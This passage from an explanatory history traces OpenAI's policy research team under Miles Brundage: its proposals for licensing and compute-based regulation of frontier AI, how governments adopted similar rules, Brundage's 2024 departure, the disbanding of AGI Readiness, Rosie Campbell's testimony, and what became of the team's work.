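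Licensing was the most controversial option. A company might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release and the company might already be using it internally. They compared this with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. But they thought licensing the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive, and reserved it for cases where the potential harm was very large and other rules seemed inadequate.

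A regulator would also need to know in advance which models to cover. One simple option was to regulate any general model whose training used more than a threshold number of calculations, such as 10²⁶. A company can work out its total before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to follow the rules. But algorithms improve, so a model below the threshold may eventually be as capable as earlier models above it.

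### Why regulate computing hardware

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that a government could use computing hardware, or "compute", to see what AI developers were doing and enforce its rules. Sastry was the first of 19 authors, and Brundage was among the eight who contributed most. Sarah Shoker of the geopolitics team was also an author.

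The argument starts from the premise that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to an AI model, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to track. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop particular buyers from getting them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Compute also matters a great deal to performance, and the amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

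Sastry and colleagues described three ways for governments to use this. Governments could watch AI development more closely, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs or by keeping an international register of advanced chips. They could also direct computing power towards useful research, or enforce rules through the hardware itself. The most drastic idea was to design chips that would start a risky training run only if several parties approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

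The authors disagreed about which of these policies were desirable. They warned that a chip register could help an oppressive government, a remote off switch could attract hackers, and a database of training runs would be an obvious target for spies. They recommended leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly.

Even with safeguards, rules based on compute could miss a dangerous specialised model, because such a model may need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed less than a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Cheaper chips and better algorithms will also let more people build models of any given ability. Compute controls are therefore best suited to the few companies building the most capable general models, as long as those models keep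 needing enormous amounts of hardware.

### Would licensing favour OpenAI?

An established company can gain from strict rules if it can afford to comply and new competitors cannot. It may also influence the regulator, which depends on the industry for expertise, until the regulator serves the industry rather than the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who object that licensing frontier AI could create barriers to competition, concentrate power and invite capture. This objection was especially strong because some of the people proposing licences worked for OpenAI.

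Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and named regulatory capture as a continuing risk. They wanted regulators to hire their own experts, consult a wide range of groups, and impose a waiting period before former officials could work for companies they had regulated. Governments could also subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs and act against abuses of market power. Their proposed rules would cover only frontier models, so a small company building an application on top of one would not need its own licence.

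This is a good answer for small companies, but a weaker one for a new competitor that wants to build a frontier model. Such a competitor would have to meet the standards from the start, while OpenAI already had staff and procedures for much of what the paper proposed, including external red teaming. Developers would also help pilot the practices that later became standards. The remedies for regulatory capture depend on governments building expertise that few had in 2023.

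Some of the proposals, however, would have severely constrained OpenAI. A regulator could have fined it, blocked a release or refused permission to train a model, and whistleblowers would have had legal protection. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could have asked for much less. Many of the authors also did not work for an AI company. The objection is a strong reason to design licensing carefully, but it does not show that the case for licensing was insincere or wrong.

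When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that people were right to question industry's policy ideas because of its financial interests, and he conceded that his own analysis had surely had some bias.

### What governments adopted

The closest match was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, about three months after the first version of *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to Sastry and colleagues, the order required American companies to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and the order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models.

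The first threshold is the same number that Anderljung and colleagues used as an example, and reporting and outside testing were among their main proposals. But these similarities don't prove that officials took the ideas from them. Other researchers had already proposed the checks on cloud customers. The compute paper came out four months after the order, so it could only explain and extend that policy. The order required companies to notify the government rather than get its permission, so it stopped well short of licensing.

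President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but similar ideas became law elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In September 2025, California enacted a law on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

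Academic influence is easier to trace. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cites Anderljung and colleagues for an overview of possible requirements. It also cites the AI Act, Biden's executive order and British government guidance, but those citations show only that the documents deal with the same subject as the paper.

### Whose proposals they were

The papers are good evidence of what Brundage and the people around him thought important, and of how far their interests had moved beyond OpenAI's own products, but poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the compute paper carry a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. OpenAI reviewed what its researchers published, so it presumably tolerated these proposals, but that does not mean it intended to follow them.

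The paper on agents, by Shavit and colleagues, had more visible company support. OpenAI announced it together with a programme of research grants worth $10,000 to $100,000 each. Shavit later presented the paper at an event, having joined the policy planning team in global affairs, and OpenAI introduced the research as part of global affairs' work. So at least one piece of policy research was useful to the people who dealt with governments. This does not show that OpenAI followed the seven practices when it built its agents, or that the paper changed any product decision.

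## AGI Readiness and the disbanding, as those involved describe them

By 2024 Brundage's team had become AGI Readiness, though the public record doesn't show when or why. In the post announcing his departure, Brundage lists the two teams he led as "Policy Research and then AGI Readiness". Rosie Campbell, who had run the Policy Frontiers group, has testified that she was on the readiness team in 2024. Pamela Mishkin's economics group was also part of it, so OpenAI probably renamed the old team rather than creating a new one.

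The journalist Meyer (2024) comes closest to giving a reason. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer writes that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he dealt "exclusively" with a possible superhuman AGI. That is hard to reconcile with a team that had included economists until recently. But Meyer may be right that the job was narrowing, since Brundage's name appears less often in the release documents after GPT-4.

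### Two kinds of readiness

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. In his last job at OpenAI, he came to divide this into whether OpenAI was ready to look after increasingly powerful systems and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage them, which would include regulating OpenAI and its competitors.

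Brundage could address the first question by advising OpenAI's executives and board in private, but the second required persuading governments and the public, who had good reason to discount what an OpenAI employee told them.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time.

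Brundage thought that whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready for AGI depended on the safety and security culture inside companies, the incentives that regulation created, the pace of AI progress and how hard safety turned out to be. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction. He also thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

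Brundage disliked the term AGI because it suggests an either-or threshold. A model might be good enough at hacking to need strict controls long before it could do most people's jobs, so a company that waited for AGI before preparing would prepare too late. His team had been developing a "levels of AI" framework instead. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was using a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. With a scale like this, people can discuss what precautions each level needs without first agreeing on whether AGI has arrived. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a related paper soon.

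### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. He gave three reasons and said it was hard to tell which mattered most.

Brundage wanted more time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. He hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's approach to publication review, the internal process for approving what its researchers publish. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some constraints, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

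Meyer reports this as a complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted Brundage's research. Brundage may have meant that, but he may also have meant that his own ambitions had grown beyond what the rules allowed. He doesn't name a paper that OpenAI blocked or a passage it made him cut.

Brundage also wanted to be more independent, and to be seen that way, partly because he acknowledged a problem of bias in his own work. Another reason was that people often dismissed warnings about the urgency of AI progress as hype when they came from industry. He had once argued that forecasting AI progress wasn't necessarily a good use of time, because many sensible policies don't depend on exact dates, but he had since decided that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they thought the matter was urgent.

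Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He had told the executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. He thought he could do more about the world's readiness for AGI from outside the company.

Brundage nonetheless wrote that in "many/most cases" people should consider working at OpenAI, particularly on safety, security and spreading the benefits of AI. He thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere, although OpenAI still needed some employees to push for good policy positions.

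In Meyer's Fortune article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that independent research would let Brundage "have an impact on a wider scale" and that the company was excited to learn from his work. The quoted comments don't address publication review or explain why OpenAI was disbanding the team. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones for his next project, and assured him that it wouldn't review the results before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

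Brundage is the best source on his own motives, but he had reasons to be tactful. He was considering OpenAI's offer, he wanted to stay on good terms with the industry, and he thanked Sam Altman and another senior executive, Jason Kwon, for comments on earlier versions of the post.

His message to colleagues was a little more pointed. *End of an Era*, Obsolete's newsletter article about the resignation, reproduces it in full. He told staff that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it succumbed to groupthink, and that they had an obligation to speak up, especially when it was hard. Some had told him they were sad to lose somebody willing to raise concerns, and he replied that people almost always overestimate the consequences of doing so. That counts against the idea that OpenAI had silenced him internally, though a senior adviser with direct access to the board may not be the best judge of the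 consequences for a junior researcher.

### Other explanations

Obsolete doubted that Brundage had given the whole story. OpenAI was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company as a condition of keeping the $6.6 billion it had just raised, and Brundage had said in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. The article also quotes a commenter who argued that Brundage surely had more advice to give, so if he had finished advising the executives, they must not have been listening.

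Obsolete suggests that Brundage may have kept his criticism mild on purpose, because attacking OpenAI might have put off other people who cared about safety from working there, and he thought it mattered who did. This is possible, and it fits his remarks about the importance of culture. But if his politeness counts as a sign of discontent, almost anything he wrote would have supported the suggestion. Obsolete concedes that he may simply have had few complaints.

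Meyer has a more ordinary theory. Early employees in Silicon Valley often lose parts of their jobs to senior people hired later, which is known as "getting layered". Meyer thought Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane of global affairs had already taken over some of Brundage's research on near-term policy, and that losing the economists may have been the final straw. The dates fit quite well, since OpenAI (2024) announced Ronnie Chatterji's appointment as chief economist on 22 October, the day before Brundage's post. But Brundage doesn't give any of this as a reason, and he didn't respond to Meyer before the article appeared.

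The complaint about publishing has better support, because another researcher had made a similar one two months earlier. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage did not mention lobbyists, but if Kokotajlo is right, the separation between policy research and global affairs had weakened before OpenAI disbanded the research team.

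Kokotajlo also estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. He thought those who left had given up individually. Goldman names eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman, in addition to the two leaders of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work out how to control AI much more capable than people.

An OpenAI spokesperson, without disputing the figures, replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The figures are one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and mainly concern technical safety research. They are evidence of the mood at OpenAI in the months before Brundage left, but don't show how many people his own team had lost. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some of the remaining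 Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

### Campbell's letter and testimony

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after almost three and a half years. In a farewell message on the company's Slack, which Futurism reported, she connected her decision to Brundage's departure and the end of the team. She wrote that she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of policy research, and that she was "unsettled" by changes over the previous year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the culture.

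Campbell also wrote that she was grateful OpenAI had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. She advised her colleagues to remember that the mission wasn't simply to build AGI, and to take seriously the possibility that current safety methods would fail for much more powerful systems.

In May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, to support their claim that the company had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell told the jury that the readiness team had thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It was particularly worried that a few companies might come to control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

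Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products during her time there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. When OpenAI dissolved the readiness team, it gave the members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work.

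In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, of the kind the company got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI needs enormous sums for computing if its mission of benefiting humanity requires it to build AGI itself. But if it can also fulfil that mission through research and advice, as Campbell's letter implied, the need for money is a weaker justification for closing a policy team.

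The Mendocino Voice reports that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would also disband the Superalignment team. Either she or the reporter got the date wrong. OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024, about five months before it disbanded AGI Readiness. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported at the time, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned that month.

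What Campbell told the jury about the team and her reasons for leaving agrees with what she wrote in 2024, even though Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that helped his case and she was remembering events from 18 months before. The main thing missing from the reported testimony is her gratitude for the support OpenAI had given the research.

Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. Because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, its verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI needed the readiness team to fulfil its mission.

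### What happened to the work

The economists kept their team and got a new boss, Chatterji. In September 2025 one of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to sources in a WIRED investigation summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings.

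Some retellings are harsher than this. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore paraphrases Cunningham as accusing the team of acting like a "propaganda arm".

Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He argued that OpenAI could discuss hard subjects but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he said, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

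OpenAI may well have published more economics research while avoiding some of the most awkward subjects, so its denial doesn't fully address the complaint. Kwon's argument also has a weakness, because a company that feels responsible for solving a problem may delay releasing evidence of it until it has a solution, and governments may need the evidence sooner. However, the case against OpenAI rests mostly on anonymous sources, and Cunningham had been able to co-author research there on how people use ChatGPT. He now works at METR, which evaluates AI models.

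The economics team still exists, and in October 2026 it released data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) invites outside researchers to compare the data with other economic statistics. This gives outsiders some means of doing the research that OpenAI might not want to publish.

Other projects went to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, a month before Brundage left, to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix says the team explains the mission to staff and the public and helps keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. This work overlaps with the first of Brundage's two questions but is less definite than telling the board where OpenAI isn't ready.

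The mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. By August Achiam had left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had co-led the GPT-4 system card. It isn't clear which of Brundage's projects Achiam took on, or whether anybody continued them after the mission alignment team closed.

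OpenAI has since created a small team called Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, the primary author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was due to start as its head on 6 July 2026. Its agenda includes catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, disruption to jobs and the relationship between AI companies and governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. Brundage's team had worked on much of this. Ball, who reports to Kwon, said the team would help OpenAI's leaders shape policy on frontier AI. Nothing suggests that Strategic Futures inherited staff or projects from AGI Readiness, or that it will publish as much.

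Brundage went on to work on the world's readiness from outside OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. The audits are meant to address a problem he described when he left OpenAI. Companies are tempted to cut corners on safety because they assume their competitors will and can't check, but none of them wants to reveal valuable secrets to prove it is careful. An auditor can inspect the confidential evidence and publish only the conclusions.
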